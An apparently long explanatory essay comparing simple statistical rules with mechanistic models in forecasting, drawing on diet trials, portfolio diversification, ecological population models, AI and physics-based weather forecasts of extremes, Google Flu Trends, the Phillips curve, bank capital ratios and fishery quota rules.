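After one trial, a person's own result predicts their typical result much less accurately than the population average does, even though it is the only evidence specifically about them. After nine trials, their own average and the population average are equally good predictors. With n trials, the best prediction puts a weight of n / (n + 9) on the person's own average and the rest on the population average. For example, if people lose 4 kg on average and someone loses 8 kg in their first trial, the best prediction of their typical loss is 4.4 kg. If they average 8 kg over nine trials, the best prediction is 6 kg.

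These figures are errors in predicting a person's typical response. If we predicted the result of their next trial instead, every squared error in the table would be 9 higher, because that trial will be noisy too, but the same method would still be best.

The example compares two black-box predictions, since neither average models digestion or hormones. The same tradeoff would apply to a mechanistic model of the person's metabolism. Including the right processes reduces bias, but estimating their parameters from a few noisy trials adds variance.

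### When is it better to ignore information?

In 2009 the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton used this trade-off to explain why people's rules of thumb can work so well. In one example, they fit curves to London's daily temperatures over a year. A curve with many bends fits the sampled days more closely than a smoother curve, but it predicts the other days less well because some of its bends follow chance variation in the sample.

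Gigerenzer and Brighton also studied a rule called *take-the-best*. To guess which of two cities has more people, the user checks the most reliable clue first, such as whether one city is a capital. If that doesn't separate the cities, the user tries the next most reliable clue, and so on until one does, then ignores the rest. The user ranks the clues without considering how much they overlap. Gigerenzer and Brighton found that this rule could predict better than more elaborate methods when the samples were small. A version that accounted for the overlap lost much of the advantage, because the extra relationships were hard to estimate.

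*Arithmetic models better than you think*, an essay on research that the psychologist Paul Meehl began in the 1950s, reports that simple linear models also outperform experts, even when the experts have extra information. Variance is probably part of the reason, since an expert, unlike a formula, may weigh the same facts differently on different days.

A method that uses all the data can still predict better than a simple rule that ignores some of it. In the diet example, the population average predicts better than a person's own average after three trials, but a mix of the two predicts better than either. A simple rule has the clearest advantage over methods that rely too heavily on small samples, and is less likely to beat methods that account for the uncertainty in their estimates.

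### Equal shares

A simple rule for investors is to put 1/N of their money in each of the N assets available. The usual alternative comes from the economist Harry Markowitz, who showed in 1952 how to find the portfolio with the best trade-off between expected return and risk. His method needs an expected return for each asset, a measure of how much each return varies, and a measure of how each pair of returns moves together. That makes 350 numbers for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. In practice, investors have to estimate them from past prices.

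DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal versus naive diversification*, compared equal division with 14 models, including Markowitz's method and versions designed to reduce estimation error. They used seven sets of real returns and tested each portfolio on data its model had not used. None of the 14 was consistently better than equal division on measures that included the Sharpe ratio (the return above that of a safe investment, divided by its variability) and turnover (the amount of trading required). DeMiguel and colleagues concluded that estimation error more than cancelled the gain from optimising.

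DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated, using figures that match the US stock market, that Markowitz's method and its extensions would need around 3,000 months of returns to beat equal division with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. Gigerenzer retold this as a wait of 500 years. Collins quotes that version in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* but warns that the research behind it is messier. The 500-year figure is for 50 assets, and for 25 it is about 250 years. DeMiguel and colleagues also found only that no rival method beat equal division consistently, not that equal division always won.

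In 2010 Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington defended optimisation, arguing that the optimised portfolios had done badly because researchers estimated expected returns from short, recent samples. A few good years for one asset can then lead the optimiser to put far too much money in it. They found that optimised portfolios usually beat equal division when the expected returns came from longer samples, or even from rough but plausible assumptions.

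This reply doesn't change the main lesson, because both sides blame poor estimates. They disagree about whether an investor can get better ones. Many later methods accept some bias to reduce variance. Some don't estimate expected returns and look for the portfolio with the least risk. Others forbid bets that a price will fall, or blend the optimised portfolio with equal shares, much like the mix in the diet example. Their results vary with the market, the period and the cost of trading.

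The portfolio studies are evidence about simplicity, and only indirectly about mechanism. Markowitz's method uses statistics of past returns and doesn't describe how companies earn money, so equal division did at least as well as a more complicated black box.

### The true equations against the closest match

In *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data*, Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013) tested more directly whether knowing the mechanism improves forecasts. They simulated animal populations with four sets of equations and compared ways of forecasting them. One method used the equations that had produced the data, but its parameters had to be estimated from noisy counts. The model-free methods used only the counts, yet their short-term forecasts were more accurate. They also did best on seven series of laboratory flour beetle counts.

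A typical model-free method finds earlier stretches of the record that resemble the most recent one and averages what happened after them. One later test compared the latest ten readings with earlier runs of ten and used the twenty closest matches. The method works if the system tends to behave similarly after similar histories and the record is long enough to contain good matches.

With the true parameters, the true equations can't predict worse than another method on average. *The Forecast Trap* (2022) cites a proof that, under a "proper" scoring rule, no forecast expressed as probabilities has a better expected score than the process that generated the data. When Perretti and colleagues found that the true equations predicted worse, the cause must therefore have been the estimated parameters or the way the forecaster used the equations.

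Hartig and Dormann (2013), in *Does “model-free” forecasting really outperform the “true” model?*, blamed the fitting method, which failed because of chaos. Suppose a population varies around its average with a standard deviation of σ. A forecaster who always predicts the average has a typical error of σ. Another forecaster runs the true model, but any small error in the starting count grows until the simulated population is unrelated to the real one. Both populations vary by σ, so the typical error is √2 × σ, or about 1.41σ. Averaging many runs of the model would avoid the extra error, because the average of the runs approaches the population's long-run average.

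Over a long record, a false model that settles near the average can therefore fit better than the true one. Hartig and Dormann repeated the original fitting method on the logistic map with r at 3.7, where the population is chaotic. The method gave values of r that were too low, which made the simulated population stable, and it treated the real ups and downs as counting errors.

They solved this by cutting a record of 50 readings into ten pieces of five and estimating a separate starting population for each, so the simulated and real populations had little time to drift apart. Across 50 simulated datasets, the estimates of r were almost unbiased. The forecasts were only slightly worse than those made with the true parameters, and over short periods they appeared to beat the model-free forecasts.

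Hartig and Dormann's reply also has limits. They tested only the logistic map, the simplest of the four models, and expected the others to behave the same way. They took the error figures for the model-free methods from Perretti and colleagues' published results instead of running those methods themselves. Their forecasts also started from the true population, as in the original procedure, whereas an ecologist would have only a noisy count.

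Perretti and colleagues also objected that ecologists don't have the true equations outside a simulation, an objection they called "the true model myth". *Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?* accepts that this is a problem but argues that a mechanistic forecaster can detect it by checking whether the fitted model produces data like the real data. If it does, the forecaster can use simulated data to estimate how uncertain the forecasts are. The paper says that the reliability of model-free forecasts, by contrast, is unknown. This goes too far when the record is long, because a forecaster can hold back part of it and see how well the method predicts that part. The argument is much stronger when the record is short.

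### How good do the estimates have to be?

Hamilton, Lloyd and Flores (2017), in *Hybrid Modeling and Prediction of Dynamical Systems*, tested how errors in the initial parameter guesses affect a mechanistic model's forecasts. They simulated the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system with three variables and three parameters, and gave each forecasting method 500 noisy readings. The mechanistic model used the correct equations, with parameters fitted to the data from the initial guesses. When the guesses had a standard deviation of 20% of the true values, this model gave the best short-term forecasts. At 80%, its forecasts were very poor. For a parameter whose true value was 10, the guesses then had a standard deviation of 8. Fitting reduced this only to 4.81, and the fitted estimates averaged 8.03.

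A hybrid model kept two of the three equations and predicted the remaining variable from its closest matches in the past. Even with 80% uncertainty, its estimate of the same parameter was 9.77, with a standard deviation of 0.75. Dropping one equation removed an unknown parameter and made the others easier to estimate.

The flour beetles are a harder test because the equations only approximate a beetle's life. Adults lay eggs, larvae become pupae, and both adults and larvae eat the young. Hamilton and colleagues used 21 laboratory series, fitted each method to the first 37 counts, and forecast the last four. With 80% uncertainty, the full equations did far worse than the model-free method. A hybrid that dropped the equation for larvae forecast pupae and adults better than either. They concluded that no method is best everywhere, and that the mechanistic model predicts best when its errors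 and the uncertainty in its parameters are small. The exact thresholds probably depend on their fitting method, since Hartig and Dormann had shown how much a different method can change the result.

In practice, knowing the mechanism doesn't guarantee a better forecast when the data are noisy and the parameters uncertain. A fitted model can have the right equations but the wrong parameter values, and a method that uses no equations may then predict better. Better fitting can reverse that result, so the headline claim that model-free forecasting beats the correct model is misleading.

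### Other contests

The mechanistic model is sometimes the simpler one. Trappers' records of Canadian lynx are a famous test for statistical forecasting because the numbers rise and fall in cycles. In *The last word on the Canadian lynx series*, Gelman (2012) describes a small predator-prey model that Cavan Reilly and Angelique Zeringue fitted to the first 80 years of data and used to forecast the next 34. Its typical error was 1,480 animals, against 1,600 for a standard statistical model with more than twice as many parameters. Gelman considers this a decisive win, though the error was only 7.5% lower. The mechanism helped by ruling out patterns that predators and prey wouldn't produce, which left fewer parameters to estimate.

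Disease forecasts also give mixed results. In *Inference of transmission dynamics and retrospective forecast of invasive meningococcal disease*, three mechanistic models consistently beat a standard statistical method in one- to six-month forecasts. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* compared 14 statistical and mechanistic models on a wide range of simulated epidemics. Each model was the best at some point and the worst at another.

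Chakraborty, Wang and Ramazi (2026), in *Turning mechanistic models into forecasters by using machine learning*, used a program to find equations from data and let some parameters change over time. A second program predicted those changes from the weather. The combination beat two purely statistical machine-learning methods on most of the datasets, which included gases from oil-sands ponds and bacteria in lakes. But two of the four datasets were simulations, and one of these came from epidemic equations with the same kinds of terms the program was searching for. Because the equations came from the data, a good forecast doesn't show that they describe the real mechanism.

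Many of these comparisons change several things at once, including the size of the model, the data it uses and the effort spent adjusting it. *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* proposes a fairer test for models that predict how cells respond to drugs. Researchers would compare a model containing known biochemical rules with an otherwise identical one without them, using the same data and computing budget. The paper treats the benefit of the rules as not yet demonstrated.

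Buckner, Meunier and colleagues (2026) came close to this design in *Recovering complex ecological dynamics from time series using state-space universal dynamic equations*. They used neural networks, which can learn almost any relationship from data, and replaced parts of some networks with known ecological equations. Across three simulated and two real systems, they report that adding known equations had "mostly negative effects on forecasting skill". For cowcod, a Pacific fish, the networks without known equations gave the best forecasts five to ten years ahead. In a simulated kelp forest, though, networks with known equations forecast better than those without.

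The kelp forest also had a tipping point below which sea urchins ate the kelp faster than it could grow back. The networks alone were poor at finding it. Models with a known equation for kelp growth found it more often, and they were most reliable when the researchers supplied the growth rate instead of estimating it. In data from a desert grassland in New Mexico, a flexible model of competition between plants generally gave better forecasts, but a model built around how plants affect the soil gave steadier estimates of the rainfall below which shrubs would replace the grass.

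## What happens to each approach when conditions change?

Most forecasting contests test methods in conditions much like those they were trained on. When conditions change, a good method can fail suddenly, and how it fails depends on what changed. The inputs may fall outside the range anyone has tried. Someone may change how the system works inside while the inputs stay ordinary. Or people may find out that someone is using a rule and change their behavior in response.

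### The motor and the switch

Suppose people have turned the crank of Wentworth's gearbox by hand at 20 to 100 turns a minute, and the wheel has always turned twice as fast. Then someone attaches a motor that turns the crank 3,000 times a minute. A statistical model that fits a straight line to the readings predicts that the wheel will turn 6,000 times a minute. A model that averages the closest past readings predicts about 200, because the fastest readings were taken with the crank at 100. Both models fit the hand-turned data well, so those data can't show which to trust at motor speed. Someone who has looked inside and seen a gear with 40 teeth driving one with 20 can rule out 200, since the wheel has to turn twice for each turn of the crank as long as the teeth hold.

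In *Gears vs Behavior*, Wentworth also imagines a never-used switch on top of the box that disconnects the gears. Once someone throws it, cranking at an ordinary 60 turns a minute moves nothing, but both statistical models still predict 120. More readings from before the switch was thrown wouldn't help, because the gears were connected for all of them. Someone who opens the lid can see what the switch does before anyone touches it.

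The mechanic has this advantage only if she inspects the machine after it changes. If a gear loses its teeth overnight and she works from yesterday's drawing, her prediction will be as wrong as the statistician's. When the wheel stops, she at least knows which parts could have failed. But a crude black-box rule, "the wheel will do what it did a minute ago", is also accurate again within a minute, and its user doesn't need to find the fault.

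### The Phillips curve

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published almost a century of British data in which wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Others found a similar pattern for prices, and some economists concluded that a government could keep unemployment low for good by accepting more inflation. In 1976 Robert Lucas wrote, in a passage that *Gears vs Behavior* quotes, that this idea had gone "from obvious fallacy to cornerstone of the theory of economic policy". He argued that statistical relationships like these depend on how people behave under the existing policy, and that a new policy can change their behaviour. This argument is now called the *Lucas critique*.

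Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had already explained in the late 1960s why the Phillips curve would break down. A simple version of their argument, with every figure in per cent, is:

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Employers hire more when prices rise faster than people expected, because the wages they agreed in advance have fallen relative to the prices they charge. Suppose inflation is 2%, everyone expects it to stay there, and unemployment is 6%. If the government raises inflation to 6%, unemployment falls to 4%, which fits the old data. Then people come to expect 6% inflation and ask for higher wages, and unemployment returns to 6% with inflation still at 6%. If the government now cuts inflation to 4%, unemployment rises to 7%, leaving both inflation and unemployment higher than at the start.

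In the 1970s many countries did have high inflation and high unemployment together, which people called *stagflation*. The episode counts in favour of Friedman and Phelps because they made their prediction beforehand, but it is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be because jumps in the price of oil also raised inflation and unemployment.

Testing the Phillips curve on held-out historical data would not have revealed the problem, because all of the data came from before the policy that broke the relationship. The relationship could be accurate as long as nobody acted on it. Officials who learn to game a measured target cause a similar failure.

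After Lucas, economists increasingly built their models from the decisions of individual households and firms. In 2010 Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak found that a standard model of this type forecast US inflation and growth very poorly, although statistical forecasts and expert judgement did equally poorly. Lucas's argument also applies to these models if they get people's behaviour wrong. For example, a modeller might assume that workers expect next year's inflation to equal this year's, but workers may stop forming their expectations that way when policy changes. A model built from individual decisions can be more useful than a statistical one for working out what a new policy would do, but it has to describe how people will respond to that policy.

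### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasting allows a more direct comparison because both approaches forecast the same days. Physics-based models simulate the atmosphere cell by cell, while learned models are neural networks fitted to decades of past weather. A learned model predicts a few hours ahead, then uses that prediction as input for the next step. Learned models still depend on physics through their training data, which usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

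Learned models can match or beat the best physics-based forecasts of ordinary weather, and they run tens of thousands of times faster. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether they can also forecast storms unlike any in their training data. They removed strong storms from the training data of a learned model called FourCastNet. A tropical cyclone is stronger when the air pressure at its centre is lower, so they deleted every moment from the 1979 to 2015 records when pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5, and a quarter of the data. For comparison, they made a training set of the same size by keeping the strong storms and removing other moments at random. They made two more sets that left out strong storms in just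 one region, the Western Pacific for one set and the North Atlantic for the other. They trained five models on each of these four sets and five on the full data, then tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

The models with strong storms in their training data forecast the Category 5 storms fairly well, though they tended to underestimate their strength. The models trained without strong storms forecast pressures barely below 980 hPa, while the real storms went below 970. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, they forecast a moderate Category 3 storm, with no sign that anything was wrong. If a forecast started when the storm was already stronger than any in the training data, the model weakened it. These models did about as well as the others on ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and storm paths, so the usual scores would not have exposed the problem.

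Models trained on strong storms from another ocean, but none from the Western Pacific, still forecast that strong storms in the Western Pacific would intensify, and they matched the fully trained models on 3 of 13. Low-pressure storms from outside the tropics were in every training set but didn't help, probably because they get their energy in a different way. An event may therefore be out of distribution for a learned model even if every number in it has occurred before, and an event that is new to one region may be in distribution because similar events have occurred in another.

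Sun and colleagues also found that wind and pressure near the storm's centre didn't obey a basic physical balance, even in forecasts from the models trained on the full dataset. The missing balance therefore can't explain why only the models trained without strong storms failed so badly. The researchers chose FourCastNet, an older model, partly because retraining it took relatively little computing power. They expect newer models to have the same weakness, but the experiment doesn't show that they do.

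### Record heat

Record-breaking weather is a less controlled test, but it covers many more events. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) compared three leading learned models with HRES, the European weather centre's main high-resolution forecast. It counted a record whenever the temperature or wind at a place went beyond anything seen there in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. For 2020 this gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single event often set records at several neighbouring places.

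Across all weather in 2020, two of the three learned models forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three forecast wind better. But for record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at nearly every lead time. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated the temperatures of hot ones, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. They behaved much like the gearbox model that averages past readings and can't go far beyond the fastest of them.

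Part of this gap comes from what the models are trained to do. Suppose the record is 38 °C, and tomorrow has a four-in-five chance of reaching 34 °C and a one-in-five chance of reaching 40 °C. A model trained to minimize squared error will forecast the average, 35.2 °C. Over a hundred such days, it misses all 20 records but raises no false alarms. A single run of a good physics-based model gives one possible outcome, so it forecasts 40 °C on about 20 of the days. If those days fall at random, about 4 of the forecasts are right and 16 are false alarms.

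Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, found a similar pattern in forecasts for 2022. The table converts their rates for heat records into counts. The rates are pooled over forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

| For every 100 heat records | Forecast correctly | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
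| GraphCast (learned) | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora (learned) | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather (learned) | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES ranks first on a score that looks only at records that happened and so ignores false alarms. Biegert and colleagues also used a score that counts false alarms, and the learned models did better on it at longer ranges. But that score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss, whereas anyone who has to warn people about deadly heat needs a score that penalises misses more. Most of the models' forecasts contained about the same amount of information about which records were coming. The earlier study had also tried to account for false alarms by checking the occasions when a model forecast a record, and HRES had still done best.

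A fairer comparison is between forecasts that give probabilities. Weather centres produce these by running a model many times from slightly different starting points, and newer learned models can also generate many possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) uses the Brier score to compare two such learned models, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, with the European centre's 50 physics-based runs. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. For heat records three days ahead, WeatherNext2's score was 24% lower than the physics-based runs' score, and WeatherGen's was 21% lower.

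The physics-based forecasts also missed many records completely. Between 39% and 45% of heat records, depending on the range, were hotter than any of the 50 runs predicted, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext2. So building in the physics didn't prevent a large and systematic error at the extremes. A simple statistical correction, fitted to the physics-based model's forecasts from earlier years, cut complete misses to between 9% and 16%, but the corrected forecasts still had worse Brier scores than the learned models.

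These results cover one variable in one year, and they depend partly on which data the forecasts are checked against. Against ERA5, the physics-based runs predicted heat records better at some lead times. But the learned models again did better when Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, with Brier scores for records 7% to 19% lower. They say their results don't rule out poor forecasts of events outside the range of the training data. Many local records fall within that range, since a record March temperature in London would be ordinary in July.

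Forecasts of tropical cyclones are similarly mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext2, predicted the location of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 better than the physics-based runs did. But it underestimated their strongest winds for the first several days, while the physics-based runs were closer. Rare paths may also be a problem. According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), Pangu-Weather forecast typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

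The claim that learned models can't forecast extremes is therefore too broad. The experiment with the deleted storms is still the best evidence of a failure to extrapolate. All of its models had the same training goal, so a tendency to forecast averages can't explain the difference between them. The experiment suggests that a learned model is least reliable when its training data contain no events that work like the coming one. In that case a physics-based forecast is a useful check, even if the learned model has the better record on ordinary days.

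### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends was a black-box forecast that failed publicly. It used Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu. According to *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022), its engineers picked 45 variables from 50 million search queries and fitted them to data from 2003 to 2007. In a test on 2007 and 2008, the estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because correlation ignores constant errors. For example, forecasts of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15.

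Google's flu model was trained on data in which flu came in winter, and its estimates were too low when swine flu spread in the summer of 2009. Google then increased the number of variables to about 160. The new version's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013, sometimes by more than half. One likely reason is that people searched for flu because they had read about it in the news, not because they were ill. Google updated the model twice more and shut it down in 2015.

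Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends' estimates with a rule that predicts each week's share of doctor visits that were for flu will be the same as the previous week's. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points, against 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. This comparison slightly favors the rule because it used weekly figures that health officials had revised after publication. With the figures as first published, the errors were 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google Flu Trends.

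Castle (2021) argues in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* that the last-week rule succeeds because it adapts quickly, not because it is simple. Suppose flu visits have stayed around 2% for years and then jump to 5%. A model with 2% built in as the normal level is about 3 percentage points too low every week until somebody fixes it. The last-week rule is 3 points too low once, and then predicts 5%. The rule adjusts whether the jump came from a new virus, a school term or a change in how doctors report flu, because the latest figure already includes the effect.

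The flu data support Castle. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tried a rule that copied the figure from the same time a year earlier. That rule was just as simple, but it missed the swine flu and had an average error of 0.73 points, nearly twice that of Google Flu Trends. A complicated model can also adapt quickly if its designers make it give enough weight to recent errors.

Fast updating makes forecasts less accurate when conditions are stable. If flu visits only vary at random around a steady 2%, the last-week rule's typical error is about 1.4 times that of always predicting 2%, because it adds last week's random variation to this week's. The rule also falls behind when the level keeps moving. In an epidemic that doubles every week, its forecast is always half the true figure. And it provides no way to work out what closing the schools would do.

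Like the operator's feedback rule, the last-week rule works only when results arrive quickly and errors are tolerable. Flu figures arrive every week, and being wrong for one week is tolerable. A city with five days to prepare for a Category 5 storm can't rely on learning from its errors, because the first could be disastrous.

### A mechanism too small to notice

A mechanistic model can also fail outside familiar conditions, because it always leaves something out. Suppose a model of a skydiver includes gravity but not air resistance. After one second it predicts a speed of 9.8 metres per second, and the true speed is about 9.7. After thirty seconds it predicts 294, while a real skydiver levels off at around 55. Air resistance was present from the start, but its effect in the first second was too small for a test to reveal. The model fails even though it describes gravity correctly. Similarly,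 the person who calculated the gearbox's speed from its teeth will be wrong if the motor makes the gears hot enough to melt.

Before the financial crisis of 2008, many central bank models that represented the economy through households and firms didn't include banks that could fail. This omission did little harm while banks were sound, but in 2008 it meant the models missed the main way that losses on American mortgages spread to the rest of the economy. Something similar may have happened with Covid-19. The simplest epidemic models assume that people keep meeting each other at the same rate, which is roughly true in an ordinary flu season but wasn't in 2020. Castle reports that statistical forecasts beat epidemiological ones during parts of the pandemic, though missing data on the virus could also explain this.

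Someone with a mechanistic model can at least ask what it leaves out and when that would start to matter. An engineer who knows about air resistance can work out that it will be important for a long fall without running a test. The risk is that after years of accurate forecasts in ordinary conditions, people will think they no longer need to ask.

| What changes | Black-box rule fitted once | Black-box rule that updates quickly | Mechanistic model |
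|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs leave the range seen before | Often fails, unless the data include events that work the same way | Recovers if results come quickly and the first error is affordable | Works if it includes the mechanisms that now matter |
| Someone alters the inside of the system | Fails if the change affects the output | Recovers after a delay | Fails until someone includes the change |
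| People respond to the rule | Fails when their response changes the old pattern | Follows behind, and may prompt new responses | Works if it predicts how people will respond |

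## Do simple rules work for banks, fisheries and economies?

Bank supervisors, fishery managers and central bankers steer systems that they can't fully model and can rarely experiment on. In all three fields, officials have argued over whether to base decisions on one or two observed quantities or on a detailed model. Simple rules have done surprisingly well, although banks, unlike fish stocks, can study a rule and change their behavior to suit it.

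### Two measures of a bank's safety

A bank's *capital* is what its owners would have left if it sold its assets at their stated value and repaid its debts. A bank with assets of 100 and debts of 96 has capital of 4, so it can lose up to 4 and still repay everyone. Its *leverage ratio*, capital divided by total assets, is 4%.

The *risk-weighted capital ratio* divides a bank's capital by its total assets, with safer assets counting for less. Under the Basel Accord of 1988, the first international agreement on bank capital, a loan to a company counted in full, a mortgage counted for half, and a bond from a rich country's government counted for nothing. Banks needed capital of at least 8% of this weighted total.

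| | Bank A: 50 in government bonds, 50 in mortgages | Bank B: 100 in company loans |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 4 | 4 |
| Leverage ratio | 4% | 4% |
| Risk-weighted assets | 25 | 100 |
| Risk-weighted ratio | 16% | 4% |

Bank B is probably riskier, and only the risk-weighted ratio reflects this. But the weights may be wrong. If house prices are about to halve, Bank A may be the weaker bank even though its risk-weighted ratio is four times Bank B's.

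In 2004 a second accord, Basel II, let banks work out many of the weights with their own statistical models. In *The dog and the frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012), both at the Bank of England, estimated that a large bank's models could easily contain several million parameters. A typical model of loan losses drew on 20 to 30 years of data, barely one cycle of boom and crisis, so its estimates were likely to have a high variance. Haldane and Madouros thought regulators could learn from how a dog catches a frisbee. The dog runs so that its angle of gaze to the frisbee stays roughly constant, without calculating the frisbee's path.

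### Which ratio picked out the banks that failed?

Haldane and Madouros looked at about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. In the financial crisis that followed, 37 of them collapsed or needed government intervention. The leverage ratios of these 37 had been on average 1.2 percentage points lower than those of the survivors, a statistically significant difference. The two groups' risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly.

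*Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2014) also found that simple measures often did better than complex ones. The researchers studied 116 large banks, of which 42 failed, and looked for the cutoff on each measure that best separated the failures from the survivors. For the leverage ratio, the best cutoff was 4.15%; 74% of the failed banks and 35% of the survivors fell below it, a gap of 39 percentage points. The best cutoff for the risk-weighted ratio gave a gap of about 22 points. Both gaps overstate how well the measures would predict failures, because the researchers chose the cutoffs after seeing which banks had failed.

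A more serious limitation is that, at the end of 2006, banks were still reporting ratios based on the few broad weights of 1988. The leverage ratio therefore outperformed those crude weights rather than a model with millions of parameters.

Aikman and colleagues tested the newer weights in a simulation. They generated long histories of company defaults from records for 1920 to 2011. An imaginary bank then used a model to set its capital from the default rates of the previous five years, the shortest period that Basel II allowed. Losses were supposed to exceed capital once in 1,000 years, but exceeded it about ten times as often because the required capital shrank during quiet periods. With fixed weights, losses never exceeded capital. The fixed weights required about 50% more capital, but they still did better when the researchers scaled them down to require the same capital on average. When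 the model used about 20 years of data, losses exceeded capital at close to the intended rate. The models also did better on the riskiest loans, partly because they required two to three times as much capital for them.

Haldane and Madouros found the opposite among about 8,500 US banks, most of them small. A low risk-weighted ratio was a significant warning sign, and a low leverage ratio was not. They suggest that the risks of small banks may be easier to weight correctly, or that the leverage ratio may have become less informative because US banks, unlike most others, already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio.

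The second explanation seems more likely. In a further test on the same US banks, Haldane and Madouros fitted a model with five indicators to samples of 100 banks. It predicted failures among the other banks less accurately than any single indicator did, and less accurately than assuming every bank was equally likely to fail. So extra detail did not generally help with small banks. Aikman and colleagues also found that the leverage ratio did relatively badly among large US banks, whose risks were complex. Yang (2016), in *Predicting bank failures*, studied 417 failures and likewise found that each ratio predicted failure better for some banks than for others.

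Some weaknesses don't show up in a leverage ratio. Wachovia, a large American bank, had a leverage ratio of 5.6% at the end of 2006, well above the cutoff, but its unusually large holdings of subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit records) contributed to its downfall. A supervisor had to look at what the bank owned to find this problem.

### Why a plain ratio rewards risk

Suppose the minimum leverage ratio is 4%, so a bank needs $4 of capital for every $100 of assets, however risky they are. If $100 of safe bonds earns $0.50 a year more than it costs to fund, the bank makes 12.5% a year on its capital. If $100 of risky loans earns $2 more than it costs to fund, the bank makes 50%, as long as the borrowers repay. A bank that switches from the bonds to the loans keeps the same leverage ratio but becomes more likely to fail.

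Haldane and Madouros accept this objection and suggest giving the two ratios more equal standing. A bank that bought only risky loans would then fall short on the risk-weighted ratio, and one that piled up assets with misleadingly low weights would fall short on the leverage ratio.

Regulators in 2026 use both ratios, but they have been giving the leverage ratio a smaller role. A US rule that took effect in April reduced the extra leverage requirement for the largest banks. *Bulletin 2025-41* (2025), from the OCC, a US bank regulator, says the ratio should be a backstop and should not discourage low-risk, low-return business. According to American Banker's *Regulators finalize revised leverage rule for big banks*, the change cuts required capital by less than 2% for the banking groups but by 28% for some of their subsidiaries. The Bank of England also plans to relax its leverage rule, which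 had become the binding requirement for three of seven major British banks. Zawya's *Bank of England sets out plan to ease bank leverage rules* reports that some members of the responsible committee worried this could increase borrowing in financial markets.

The risk-weighted rules are becoming simpler. Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026) describes a proposal US regulators made in March 2026 to use a single method for banks with at least $700 billion in assets. The proposal would remove banks' own credit risk models from the calculation, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026). It would also lower the largest banks' capital requirements by about 5%, whereas a 2023 draft would have raised them by up to 20%. In early December the Federal Reserve's head of supervision expected to complete the rules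 by the end of the year, Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reports.

Small US banks can choose to follow a leverage ratio alone. Regulators lowered the required ratio from 9% to 8%, effective July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies finalize changes to enhance community bank leverage ratio* (2026). Limiting this option to small banks is nearly the reverse of what Haldane and Madouros recommended, since they thought the case for relying on the leverage ratio was strongest for the largest and most complex banks.

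### Setting a fishing quota

Fishery managers can't count the fish in the sea, but they can send a research ship to tow the same kind of net through the same area every year. The average catch per tow is a *survey index*, which should rise and fall with the stock. A simple catch rule uses the index to set the quota:

next quota = current quota × (1 + k × yearly trend in the index)

The manager finds the trend by fitting a line through, say, the last five surveys. The number k sets how strongly the quota responds to that trend. Suppose the quota is 1,000 tonnes, k is 0.4, and the index has been falling by 10% a year. The next quota is 1,000 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.10), or 960 tonnes. If the index keeps falling at that rate, the quota after that is about 922 tonnes. If the index instead starts rising by 5% a year, the quota grows by 2% a year. Many rules also limit how much the quota can change in one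 year, so that crews and fish processors can plan.

The usual alternative is a *stock assessment*. Scientists fit a mechanistic model of the fish population to data such as the ages of the fish caught, estimate how many fish are alive, and calculate how many the boats can safely take. They often repeat this every year.

A catch rule is a form of feedback, so delays or a badly chosen k can make it fail. Managers can't risk discovering this on a real stock, so scientists test the rule on simulated ones. A computer program simulates fish that breed, grow and die. Each year, it produces a survey result with realistic errors, the rule sets a quota from that result alone, and the program removes the catch. After 20 or 30 simulated years, the scientists record the total catch, how low the stock fell and how much the quota varied from year to year. They repeat this hundreds of times under different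 assumptions, such as fish that breed slowly, misleading surveys or boats that take more than they report. They then adjust k, or try another rule, until the results are acceptable across the whole range of assumptions.

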